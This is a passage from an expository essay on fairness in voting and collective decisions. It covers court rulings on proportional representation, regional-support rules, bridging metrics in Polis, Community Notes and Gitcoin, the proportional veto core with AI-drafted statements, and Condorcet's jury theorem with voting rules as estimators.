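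These cases suggest that a court can prohibit a clear violation of equality more easily than it can fully define equality. Haug reports that all sides approved of the 2008 ruling on negative vote weight. People could agree that a vote should not harm the party it is cast for without agreeing on exactly how proportional a parliament should be. When the same court tried to limit the number of overhang seats, it admitted that it could not fully justify the number 15. Strohmeier quoted that passage in a critical statement on later reform plans.

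The Swiss Parliament's *Simulationen zum Nationalratswahlrecht* notes that every proportional system deviates slightly from proportionality because no one can award half a seat. A court that demanded exact equality would have to reject every election, so courts have to tolerate some inequality. Any precise limit they set is open to the objection that a slightly different one would have been just as good.

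The objection is strong against the German limit. In 1997, the court split four to four on overhang seats, and the four judges whose view prevailed suggested 5 percent of regular seats as a guide. With 598 seats, that would allow about 30. The 24 overhang seats of 2009 would have met that standard but exceeded the later limit of 15. Der Spiegel reported that the 1997 split exactly matched which party had nominated each judge, which gives little reason to think the constitution itself settled the matter.

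The objection that the limit is arbitrary is much weaker against the ruling on Zurich. A two-seat district has a natural quorum of 33 percent, which is too high under a limit of 10, 15 or 20 percent. The critics have a better case for districts with seven or eight seats, where the exact limit matters. In a 2017 report, a committee of the Swiss Parliament complained that the court's practice contradicted its earlier rulings. An arbitrary limit can still give a sound verdict on cases that are far from it. A reasonable way to check a verdict is to see whether it changes under other defensible limits and measures.

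Montana's claim fails this check because the verdict changes with the measure. The Supreme Court was probably right not to choose a measure, but leaving the decision to Congress did not make it neutral. In 1941, Congress chose the Hill method, which gave a seat to Arkansas, a Democratic state, instead of the more Republican Michigan. Members voted along party lines, except that Michigan's Democrats opposed the bill.

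Using proportionality as the standard at all is also open to a more basic objection. The German court has said that parliament could choose a majority system, under which far more votes would have no effect, and the Swiss court demands proportional results only where a canton has chosen proportional elections. A fairly proportional system can therefore be unlawful in a country that would be free to adopt a much less proportional one. The courts respond that a legislature must follow its own basic decision consistently. This is a good reason to hold the legislature to the system it offered voters, but it makes the standard depend on that choice rather than on equality alone.

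*Germany's Mixed-Member Electoral System* (2012) blames both parliament and the court for taking equality of outcome to an extreme. This criticism is partly persuasive for the limit on overhang seats and the extra seats that followed. It is weak for the ruling on negative vote weight, because there is no reason in either a proportional or a majority system for a vote to hurt the party it was cast for.

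## Broad support as a majority, a spread across groups or the absence of a veto

A parliament can divide its seats among parties in proportion to their votes, but a country elects only one president and a joint statement has only one text. When only one option can win, organisations tend to ask that it have broad support. They may mean that many people back it, that its supporters come from different parts of the community, or that no sizeable group finds it unacceptable.

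### Large numbers and high average ranks

Suppose ten voters rank four options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 7 | D, E, F, G |
| 3 | E, F, G, D |

On the simplest reading, the option with the most approvals has the broadest support. D wins by 7 to 3 if everyone approves only their favourite, but E wins with 10 approvals to D's 7 if everyone approves their top two. D is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the others by 7 to 3, and it has the two-thirds supermajority that many organisations require for important decisions. But E has the better average rank, 1.7 against 1.9 for D, so it wins the Borda count by 23 points to 21.

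A supermajority requirement guarantees more supporters than a simple majority, but it doesn't take into account how strongly the remaining voters oppose the winning option. D meets the two-thirds requirement although three of the ten voters consider it the worst option. The requirement also favours the status quo, because an organisation usually keeps its existing policy when no proposal reaches the threshold.

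### Support in every region

Some constitutions require a winner's votes to be spread across regions. Under Nigeria's 1999 constitution, a presidential candidate needs more votes than any rival and at least a quarter of the votes in each of at least two-thirds of the 36 states and the Federal Capital Territory. Kenya's 2010 constitution requires more than half of all votes and at least a quarter of the votes in each of more than half of the 47 counties.

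Both rules make it hard to win with the votes of a single region or ethnic group, but they are much weaker than a requirement of support in every region. A candidate could win in Nigeria without a single vote in 12 states, and in Kenya without a single vote in 23 counties.

The wording of these rules has also caused disputes. In 1979 Nigeria had 19 states, and two-thirds of 19 is 12⅔. Shehu Shagari had a quarter of the votes in twelve states but only about a fifth in Kano, the thirteenth. The electoral commission decided that Shagari needed only a quarter of two-thirds of Kano's votes:

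1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, or about 16.7 percent.

The Supreme Court upheld the victory, although rounding up to 13 whole states would have been at least as natural. After the 2023 election, opponents of Bola Tinubu argued that the word "and" made a quarter of the votes in the capital territory a separate requirement, which Tinubu had not met. The court rejected that reading.

A regional requirement can leave an election without a winner, so it needs a fallback. In Kenya, the two leading candidates then go to a second round, and the one with more votes wins, wherever those votes come from.

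### One set of approvals, three winners

Regions have official borders, but the division that matters may be between people with different opinions. Suppose there are two such groups, of 70 and 30 voters, who approve three proposals as follows:

| | Group of 70 | Group of 30 | Total approvals | Lowest group rate | Product of the group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 (97%) | 2 (7%) | **70** | 7% | 0.06 |
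| B | 45 (64%) | 18 (60%) | 63 | **60%** | 0.39 |
| C | 35 (50%) | 24 (80%) | 59 | 50% | **0.40** |

Proposal A has the most approvals and is the only one with two-thirds support, but only two members of the smaller group approve it. A rule like Nigeria's, which required approval from a quarter of each group, would exclude A and elect B.

B also has the highest minimum, meaning the lowest approval rate in any group. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure to select statements that bridge divides. The measure applies the worst-off-first idea of fairness to groups instead of individuals. Remesh, an online platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, ranks statements this way, usually with groups that the organisers choose in advance.

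Multiplying the group rates gives C a narrow win. Polis, another online platform, uses this measure. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two measures differ. When the groups are fixed, the product is highest for the proposal that connects the most pairs of approvers from different groups. C connects 35 × 24 = 840 pairs, B connects 45 × 18 = 810, and A connects only 68 × 2 = 136. Among proposals with exactly 60 approvals, the minimum group rate is highest when 42 come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, an equal rate in each, while the product is highest when 30 come from each.

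The product therefore gives a member of a small group more weight than a member of a large one. That may suit a peace negotiation between two sides of unequal size. In an ordinary vote, the result is harder to call broad support, since C has the fewest approvals of the three and half of the larger group does not approve it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes a similar criticism, that a statement can count as bridging without representing the whole group.

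### How Polis finds its groups

On Polis, participants write short comments and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Taiwan drew on the results when it decided how to regulate ride-hailing services. As Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, the software groups participants automatically, based on their votes. It places each person on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and a clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups.

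The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for scoring a comment. If R people in a group voted on the comment and A of them agreed, the group's estimated rate is

(A + 1) / (R + 2),

and the score is the product of these rates over all groups. The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing an extreme rate. They make little difference in the example, where C scores 36/72 × 25/32 ≈ 0.39 and B scores 46/72 × 19/32 ≈ 0.38.

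The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, designed the measure to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Without the small adjustment, a comment with 75 percent agreement in each of three groups scores 0.42. A comment with 95 percent in two groups and 40 percent in the third scores 0.36, although it has slightly more support overall if the groups are the same size.

The organisation acknowledges that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Suppose 20 voters in the group of 70 approve only A, and a different way of grouping people puts them with the other 30. The ballots and the total approvals stay the same, but both measures now choose a different winner:

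| | First group of 50 | Second group of 50 | Lowest group rate | Product of the group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 (96%) | 22 (44%) | 44% | **0.42** |
| B | 45 (90%) | 18 (36%) | 36% | 0.32 |
| C | 35 (70%) | 24 (48%) | **48%** | 0.34 |

C now wins instead of B under the minimum, and A wins instead of C under the product. B, which had the most even support under the old grouping, comes last on both measures under the new one.

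Something similar happened when Blair and colleagues applied Polis's method to real approval ballots, which 2,836 voters cast in an experiment during the 2007 French presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist whom 47 percent approved, came 11th out of 12 candidates because of how the algorithm divided voters into groups. Missing votes add to the problem, since the typical public Polis dataset contains only about 15 percent of the votes participants could have cast. When the researchers hid most of the French votes in a way that imitated Polis, the resulting rankings tended to run opposite to those from the complete ballots.

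Their remedy is to use many groupings instead of one. Each comment splits the participants into those who approve it and those who do not, and a comment's final score is its average over all these splits. In one version, *pairwise disagreement*, a comment's score is proportional to

the sum, over all pairs of its approvers, of the share of comments on which the two disagree.

A comment scores well on this measure if many people who rarely agree on anything else approve it. Bayrou ranks first. The measure is clearly better than one based on a single grouping, but the result still depends on which comments people submit. For example, ten comments about the same dispute make that dispute count ten times in the average.

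### Community Notes and the slant of a rating

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, does without groups. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as not helpful (0), somewhat helpful (0.5) or helpful (1). The forum post *Community Notes by X* explains that the underlying model treats every rating as a sum of four terms:

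rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is in general, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's slant, fₙ, so it raises the rating when the two match and lowers it when they clash. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone. X shows a note to the public only if iₙ is high enough.

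In a simplified example, 75 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 25 have a viewpoint of −1, and all are equally generous, with iᵤ = 0. The 75 all give a partisan note a 1, and the 25 all give it a 0, so its average rating is 0.75. The model then requires

μ + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and μ + iₙ − fₙ = 0,

which gives a slant of 0.5 and leaves μ + iₙ = 0.5. A second note gets an average of 0.7 from each side, so its slant is zero and μ + iₙ = 0.7. The second note has a lower average rating than the partisan one, but the model considers it more helpful.

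Meta's *Community Notes* applies the same principle, publishing a note only if people who disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that combined this approach with fixed groups, keeping every statement that did well on either the lowest group rate or the Community Notes model.

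### Gitcoin and connections between donors

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has to measure broad support in order to divide money. People donate to projects, and Gitcoin adds subsidies from a fixed pool. It originally used *quadratic funding*, under which donations c₁, c₂ and so on entitle a project to a total of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

If one person gives $100, the project's total is also $100, so it gets no subsidy. If a hundred people give $1 each, the total is 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. Gitcoin then scales all the subsidies down to fit the pool.

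In theory, quadratic funding gives public goods the optimal amount of money if donors care only about their own benefit. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, proved that it gives too much when donors also care about each other, so a close-knit community can draw money away from other projects. They interviewed eight volunteers who had managed funding rounds. Six said that it disproportionately rewarded the most popular projects, and some called it a "popularity contest".

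Their alternative, *connection-oriented quadratic funding*, rewards support from different groups. For each pair of groups g and h, it adds

√(donations from members of g who are not in h × donations from members of h who are not in g)

to the project's subsidy. Donors who belong to several groups have their donations divided among them.

Suppose ten people give a project $1 each. Under quadratic funding, the subsidy before scaling is 10² − 10 = $90, regardless of which groups the donors belong to. Under the new formula with two separate groups, the subsidy is zero if all ten donors come from the same group. If five come from each, it is 2 × √(5 × 5) = $10, because the formula counts the pair of groups once in each order. These dollar amounts are smaller, but after scaling only the proportions between projects matter.

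Gitcoin had little information about its donors' communities, so it treated the donors to each project as a group. From late 2023, it ran 38 rounds that distributed about $4.5 million. Managers chose the new formula, or a blend of the new and the old, in 32 of them (84 percent, although the paper's abstract gives 89 percent), and those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million. All eight interviewees thought the new formula distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. In simulations with 25 donors, the new formula produced more total welfare than quadratic funding when donors cared about each other.

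These findings are encouraging but modest. There were few interviewees, one of the researchers had worked part-time for Gitcoin, and nobody measured whether the money went to projects that benefited more people. The high adoption rate mainly shows that managers preferred the results.

An earlier version of the formula had a stronger guarantee. If all members of a group increased their donations together, the subsidy would grow only with the square root of the increase. But Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the formula dampened every donation, and all projects received similar amounts. People at Gitcoin worried that good projects no longer stood out, so Miller and colleagues gave up the guarantee.

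### The proportional veto core

Broad support can also mean the absence of serious opposition. The economist Hervé Moulin formalised this idea in 1981 as the *proportional veto core*. With n voters and m options, a group of t voters can block an option if there is a set S of other options that every member prefers to it, and

|S|/m > 1 − t/n,

where |S| is the number of options in S. The core contains the options that no group can block. A small group has to prefer nearly everything else to an option in order to block it, while a large group needs to agree on only a few better ones.

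In the example with ten voters, three rank D last, so they prefer three of the four options to it. They can block D because 3/4 = 0.75 is more than 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Two voters would be too few, since 0.75 is less than 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The other seven voters prefer D to E, but they can't block E, because 1/4 = 0.25 is less than 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. All ten voters together can block any option if they all prefer another one, so they can block F and G, which they all rank below E. The core therefore contains only E, which every voter ranks first or second, and excludes D, even though D is the Condorcet winner and seven voters rank it first.

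Nobody has to decide which groups matter, because the definition applies to every possible set of voters. The core also always contains at least one option when the number of options is finite. This is easiest to see when there is one more option than there are voters. Each voter in turn strikes out the remaining option they like least, leaving one survivor. A group of t voters trying to block the survivor cannot use any of the t options they struck out, because each of them liked the survivor better than the option they removed. Without those options and the survivor, at most n − t of the n + 1 options are left for S, which is never enough.

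The protection for minorities depends on having several options. With only two, a group needs more than half of the voters to block either one, so the core gives the same result as majority rule.

### The Habermas machine

The *Habermas machine* is an AI system that helps small groups find common ground on political questions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented it in *Science* in 2024. A language model drafts 16 joint statements from the members' written opinions, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system then applies the *Schulze rule* to the predicted rankings to choose one statement. This rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise compares chains of majority victories. The system repeats the process until it has four winning statements. The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule selects the final statement from their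 rankings.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Schulze rule is too majoritarian for this purpose. If a slight majority puts the same statement first, that statement wins, however much everyone else dislikes it. Tessler and colleagues had found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but only on average. Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for every group, and propose choosing the winner from the proportional veto core.

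How much this would help a lone dissenter depends on the number of statements. In a group of five people who rank four statements, one person can't block anything, because 3/4 is less than 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. With 16 statements, one person could block their three least favourite, because 13/16 ≈ 0.81 exceeds 0.8. So applying the core only to the final four statements would leave a lone dissenter in a group of five unprotected.

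A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so the researchers replace the share of options in S with the probability that the model generates a statement in S. They also measure how far a statement is from the core by its *critical ε*, the smallest number that can be added to the right-hand side of the inequality so that no group can block the statement. A lower value is better. In the example, D's critical ε is 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05.

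They tested several voting rules on simulated voters. For each of six political topics, a language model wrote 100 statements from the viewpoints of 100 invented people, and then ranked the statements as each of those people would. Each rule saw the rankings of only 20 voters over 20 statements. The researchers then calculated the winner's critical ε for all 100 voters and statements. The averages for three topics were:

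| How the winner was chosen | Abortion | Electoral College | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the core of the 20 voters and 20 statements | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0015 |
| Schulze rule | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0133 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0268 |
| At random | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0103 |

The order of the voting rules supports the argument, but the Schulze rule's numbers are small. One can read the critical ε as the share of voters in each group that would have to be ignored to prevent a veto. On abortion, the Schulze winner was on average about one voter in a hundred away from the core. The experiment therefore confirms that the rule offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show that the rule often overrides a large minority. However, an average can hide rare but serious cases, where a guarantee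 is most useful. Repeating the test with real people would also be useful.

Having a language model write a common-ground statement seems to be a poor substitute for asking the people concerned. When the model knew only the topic, its statements on abortion had an average critical ε of 0.0103, about the same as the Schulze winners. But when all the simulated voters were conservatives, the average rose to 0.2775, worse than the 0.1751 for a statement picked at random. Giving the model descriptions of 20 voters reduced it to 0.1065, while choosing from the core of the sample gave 0.0013.

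### Whether copies should count

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule because it is *clone-proof*, or independent of clones, which means that adding near-copies of an option does not help or hurt the other options. This seems important when a language model may write the same thing many times in slightly different words.

Chooi and colleagues think clone-proofness can be a disadvantage. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. A clone-proof rule treats the 99 statements as one, so the insult wins. The minority prefers 99 percent of the statements to the insult, so under the proportional veto core it can block the insult if it makes up more than 1 percent of voters. They add that a single voter's ranking can stop clone-proofness from applying,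 as with Nader and Gore.

However, counting copies lets whoever supplies the options influence the result. Suppose someone adds a fifth option to the example with ten voters, a slightly worse copy of D that everyone ranks just below D. The three voters who dislike D still prefer only three options to it, and 3/5 = 0.6 is less than 0.7, so they can no longer block it. The other seven now prefer two options to E, and 2/5 = 0.4 is more than 0.3, so they can block E. The core changes from E to D, although nobody's opinion has changed.

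Which side is right depends on whether the number of similar statements reflects how common an opinion is. If organisers draw voters at random and generate one statement for each, as in the experiments, a common type of statement reflects a common opinion, and it makes sense to count it more than once. If anyone can submit unlimited statements, repetition mostly reflects effort, and the case for clone-proofness is much stronger. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. An organisation that promises minorities a proportional veto should therefore publish how it generates the options along with the voting rule.

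### Faked differences

All of these methods reward agreement between people who seem different, which gives people a reason to seem different. According to Miller and colleagues, Gitcoin considered grouping donors by the exact set of projects they supported but dropped the idea because teams could exploit it. Each member of a team promoting one project could also give a tiny amount to a different selection of other projects, and the formula would then treat every member as a separate group. One interviewee complained of the opposite mistake, in which donors who independently judged the same projects to be good looked like a single group, so their support counted for less.

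Community Notes has a related weakness. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and they propose a version that is harder to manipulate.

The proportional veto core doesn't use groups, so voters can't manipulate it by faking them, but they can exaggerate their opposition. Suppose the three voters in the example really rank D second, behind E. They then can't block D, and the core contains both D and E. If they rank D last instead, they can block it, and the core contains only E.

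These methods can still be useful, since total approvals are also vulnerable to fake accounts and organised campaigns. Groups that organisers fix in advance, such as regions, are harder to fake than groups that software infers from behaviour, but they are more likely to miss the division that matters. When the stakes are high, it is sensible to calculate the result under several reasonable groupings and be suspicious of a winner that depends on one of them.

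### Bland winners

Another objection is that the option with the broadest support will say very little. Two sides may both accept a vague statement because each interprets it differently. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, expected to find this pattern and did not. They measured a statement's ambiguity by how much simulated readers disagreed about what it would permit or prohibit in particular cases. In four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, ambiguous statements were no better at winning support in both opinion groups.

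In groups whose members had started out on opposite sides, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements from the Habermas machine, and more people slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity seems to have reduced enthusiasm among supporters without winning over opponents.

This evidence against a common assumption is useful but limited. Dong and colleagues checked their simulated readers against real ones on only one subject, university speech policies, and found a moderate correlation of 0.48. A statement, such as a promise to publish the minutes of a meeting, can also be bland without being ambiguous. In a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the comment with the best pairwise disagreement score was that something had to be done about inequality and that the $15 minimum was a good if imperfect start. It had 72 percent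 approval but would not have helped the city much in designing the policy.

The best protection is probably to limit the ballot to options that would settle the question. Chooi and colleagues also suggest choosing the option in the core with the highest Borda score, which would favour options people actively like over those they merely tolerate. A compromise is not necessarily a bad result, since there is some evidence that people favour compromises when they judge outcomes for a group.

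### The power to block

Methods that protect minorities also give them power over everyone else. In the example with ten voters, three prevent the other seven from getting their first choice, D. If the seven care deeply about D and the three only mildly dislike it, the seven lose much more than the three gain, but we can't tell from the rankings whether this is the case.

Defenders of the proportional veto core can answer part of this objection by pointing out that the majority can veto options too, and that its veto is stronger. With ten voters and four options, seven voters who agree can block the two options they like least, while the other three can block only one. Because at least one option always survives, a minority can't cause deadlock by refusing everything. Under a two-thirds requirement, slightly more than a third of the voters can reject every proposal and keep the status quo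 indefinitely. An organisation that worries about obstruction therefore has more reason to object to supermajority requirements than to the core.

The reply is less convincing when the minority objects to something it has no right to prevent. The core is defined without regard to why people rank an option last, so it gives the same protection to a minority that objects to an insult and to one that objects to equal treatment of its neighbours. Protecting rights such as equal treatment requires restricting which options are on the ballot.

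A veto is also hard to defend when the question has a correct answer. In the Community Notes example, everyone on one side rated the partisan note 1 and everyone on the other rated it 0. An accurate note that one side did not want to believe could just as easily get the same ratings.

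## Ground truth: treating votes as evidence about a correct answer

A note correcting a misleading post is accurate or inaccurate regardless of what its raters think. Someone deciding such a question may want the right answer and care little about broad support or fair shares. The votes then matter only as evidence about a *ground truth*, a correct answer that exists independently of them.

### Could all the voters be wrong?

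To test whether this aim makes sense, one can ask whether all the voters could be wrong, and what would show it. Suppose a town is consulting its residents about a new bus route:

| Question | What would show that everyone was wrong |
|---|---|
| How many people live within 500 metres of the route? | A count |
| Will the route carry 2,000 passengers a day in its first year? | Ticket sales, a year later |
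| Would it take more cars off the road than a cycle lane? | Traffic counts, but only for whichever one the town builds |
| Should the town spend the money on transport or on parks? | Nothing that both sides would have to accept |

The number of residents is a matter of fact. The number of passengers is a forecast, with a correct answer that nobody can look up yet. Comparing the bus route with the cycle lane is harder, because the town will probably build only one and never learn how the other would have turned out. Choosing between transport and parks is mostly a question of value, since two residents could agree on all the data and still disagree about the choice.

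Some philosophers think that questions of value have correct answers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that treating votes as evidence does not require any particular theory of morality, as long as whatever makes an answer correct exists before the vote. A society's settled moral standards might qualify. But every method in this area assumes something about how often voters are right, and an organisation that takes this view has no agreed way to check that assumption.

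Many political questions are partly factual. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, argues that votes can serve as evidence wherever people share an objective and disagree about the means, as when directors choose the chief executive who will earn the most profit. It is less clear that voters share an objective in a presidential election, where some may be judging who would best promote the public good and others who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Printing the exact question on the ballot would at least ensure that everyone is answering the same one.

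### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem, published in 1785, concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability p > 1/2 of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

Suppose each voter is right 60 percent of the time. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are or if exactly two are:

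0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

If 101 voters choose independently between two options, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time.

The same assumptions let us calculate how strongly a vote supports an answer. In one of Young's examples, 100 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time split 55 to 45. This split is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely if the larger side is right as if the smaller side is. If both answers were equally plausible before the vote, the probability that the larger side is right is about 98 percent.

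Mistakes are easy to make when inferring the correct answer from votes. Young also considers twelve jurors of the same reliability who all vote to convict, and puts the chance that the defendant is innocent at less than one in fifty thousand. But that is the chance that twelve such jurors would all convict an innocent person, 0.4¹². If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, the chance that a person they all convicted is innocent is 1/(1 + 1.5¹²), or about one in 131.

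### Voters who copy and evidence that misleads

Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. Suppose some of the 101 voters simply copy a newspaper, and each newspaper is also right 60 percent of the time:

| How the 101 voters decide | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independently | 98% |
| 10 copy the same newspaper | 92% |
| 30 copy the same newspaper | 61% |
| 34, 34 and 33 copy three different newspapers | 65% |

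When everyone follows one of three newspapers and the followers of any two form a majority, 101 voters are exactly as reliable as three. A single block of 30 voters who follow the same newspaper reduces reliability even more. If that newspaper is wrong, the right answer needs 51 of the other 71 votes but gets only about 43 on average.

A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it does not make the votes independent, because voters may have read the same report or heard the same lying witness. Suppose the available evidence points the right way in 75 percent of cases and misleads in the other 25 percent. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time in the first group of cases and 30 percent of the time in the second, each is still right 60 percent of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). A majority of three voters is then right 64 percent of the time, almost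 as often as if their votes were independent. But a majority of 101 voters is right only about 75 percent of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise that above 75 percent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the jury theorem for cases like this, in which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. Instead of assuming that voters are always more likely to be right than wrong, they made the weaker assumption that the evidence helps voters at least as often as it misleads them to the same degree. Their theorem is a much better basis for trusting a large vote than Condorcet's original. It also suggests that an organisation with 101 voters would gain more from a second source of evidence than from another thousand voters who have read the same report.

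Condorcet's theorem also assumes that people vote for what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they may have reason not to, even if everyone wants the correct result. If a conviction requires unanimity, for example, a juror's vote affects the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts might reason that, in that case, the others' votes are strong evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict too. If several jurors reason this way, their votes no longer reveal how each of them read the evidence.

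### Giving better judges more votes

If votes are evidence, there is no obvious reason to count them equally. Young describes a central bank committee in which two members have been right about inflation 90 percent of the time and three have been right 60 percent of the time. The most reliable rule gives each member a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of the time that member has been right. A vote from either of the better two then counts about 5.4 times as much as a vote from one of the others. The committee therefore follows the better two when they agree, and the majority of the other three when they don't.

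If the members' errors are independent, this weighted vote is right 92.7 percent of the time. A vote with equal weights is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than letting one of the better members decide alone.

Anonymity, which ignores who cast which ballot, is therefore a poor axiom for this committee. Pitis and Zhang (2020) make the same distinction more generally in *Objective Social Choice*. Counting everyone equally is natural when a vote is a compromise between people's interests, but an estimate should give more weight to better-informed people. They add that unequal votes would raise problems of fairness in a national election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits David Estlund with a practical objection as well. Nobody can establish citizens' competence beyond reasonable doubt, so those who lost their vote could rightly object. Unequal weights are far easier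 to defend at a central bank, which has years of forecasts to go on.

### Voting rules as estimators

With three or more options, voters can be wrong in more than one way, so the best rule depends on which mistakes they tend to make. A *noise model* is an assumption about how likely each possible ballot is, given the correct answer. With such a model, a rule can choose the answer that would make the actual ballots most probable, called the *maximum-likelihood estimate*.

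Condorcet assumed that a voter compares each pair of options correctly with the same probability p, greater than 1/2. Young applies this to an example of Condorcet's with 60 voters, who are judging which of three policies would reduce crime most per dollar. More police beats longer prison sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25. There is no Condorcet winner. But each possible ranking agrees with a certain number s of the 180 pairwise judgements, and the probability of the votes if that ranking is correct is proportional to

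pˢ × (1 − p)¹⁸⁰⁻ˢ.

The ranking "sentences, training, police" matches 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 judgements. "Police, sentences, training" matches 100, and the other four rankings match between 76 and 94. The first ranking is therefore the most likely to be correct. If p is 0.6, the votes are about five times (1.5⁴) as probable if the first ranking is correct as they are if the runner-up is. The *Kemeny rule* chooses the ranking that matches the most pairwise judgements.

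The most likely ranking does not always begin with the option most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, notes that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. In an example Condorcet used against Borda, 41 of 81 voters prefer Peter to Paul, 60 prefer Peter to Jack, and 69 prefer Paul to Jack. Peter is the Condorcet winner, but Paul wins the Borda count by 109 to 101. Assuming all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, Peter has a 60 percent chance of being the best candidate and Paul 40 percent if voters judge each pair correctly 60 percent of the time. If voters are right only 51 percent of the time, Paul is slightly ahead, with 50 percent to Peter's 48. Peter's one-vote win over Paul is then very weak evidence, and Paul's larger win over Jack outweighs it. So people who agree on Condorcet's noise model might still disagree about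 the winner if they disagree about how accurate the voters are.

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) starts from existing rules and looks for noise models that would justify them, assuming that voters make mistakes independently and with the same probabilities. Every rule that awards points by position has such a model. For three candidates, the Borda count is the best estimator if a voter ranks the best candidate first, second or third with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. For plurality, the probabilities could be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Someone who defends plurality as a way to find the truth would therefore have to believe that voters who fail to put the best candidate first are as likely to put that candidate last as second, which seems implausible for most electorates.

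Some rules, including instant-runoff voting, have no such justification. Suppose 13 voters in one district rank three candidates: 3 vote C, A, B; 4 vote A, B, C; and 6 vote B, A, C. C drops out and A beats B by 7 to 6. In a second district, the ballots are the same except that B and C have swapped places, so A wins again. When the districts vote together, B and C have 9 first places each and A has only 8, so A drops out first. But if voters are independent and A is the most likely correct answer given each district's ballots, A must also be the most likely given all of them. So no noise model with independent voters can make the instant-runoff winner always the most likely correct answer. Conitzer and Sandholm used the same kind of argument against Copeland's rule and three others.

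These results depend on independence. Without it, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some noise model, since one can assume that voters never cast ballots on which the rule would get the answer wrong. Being a maximum-likelihood estimator is therefore a weak reason to choose a rule unless someone also defends the noise model. It also doesn't show that the rule was meant to find the truth. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some noise model exactly when it maximises the voters' total utility on some definition of utility. The Kemeny rule can also be justified either as an estimate of the truth or as a reasonable compromise, because the ranking that is most likely to be correct is also the one with the fewest disagreements with the voters.

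Since real mistakes rarely follow a simple formula, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, looked for rules that work under many noise models. They started with Condorcet's model and calculated how many votes a rule needs to recover the whole correct ranking. This number grows exponentially with the number of options for plurality, but only logarithmically for the Kemeny rule, Copeland's rule and others that follow the pairwise majorities whenever these form a ranking. With 20 options and p = 0.6, only about one voter in 6,600 would put the worst option first and one in 4,400 the second worst, so plurality needs a huge number of ballots to rank those two correctly. It needs far fewer if the goal is only to find the best option.

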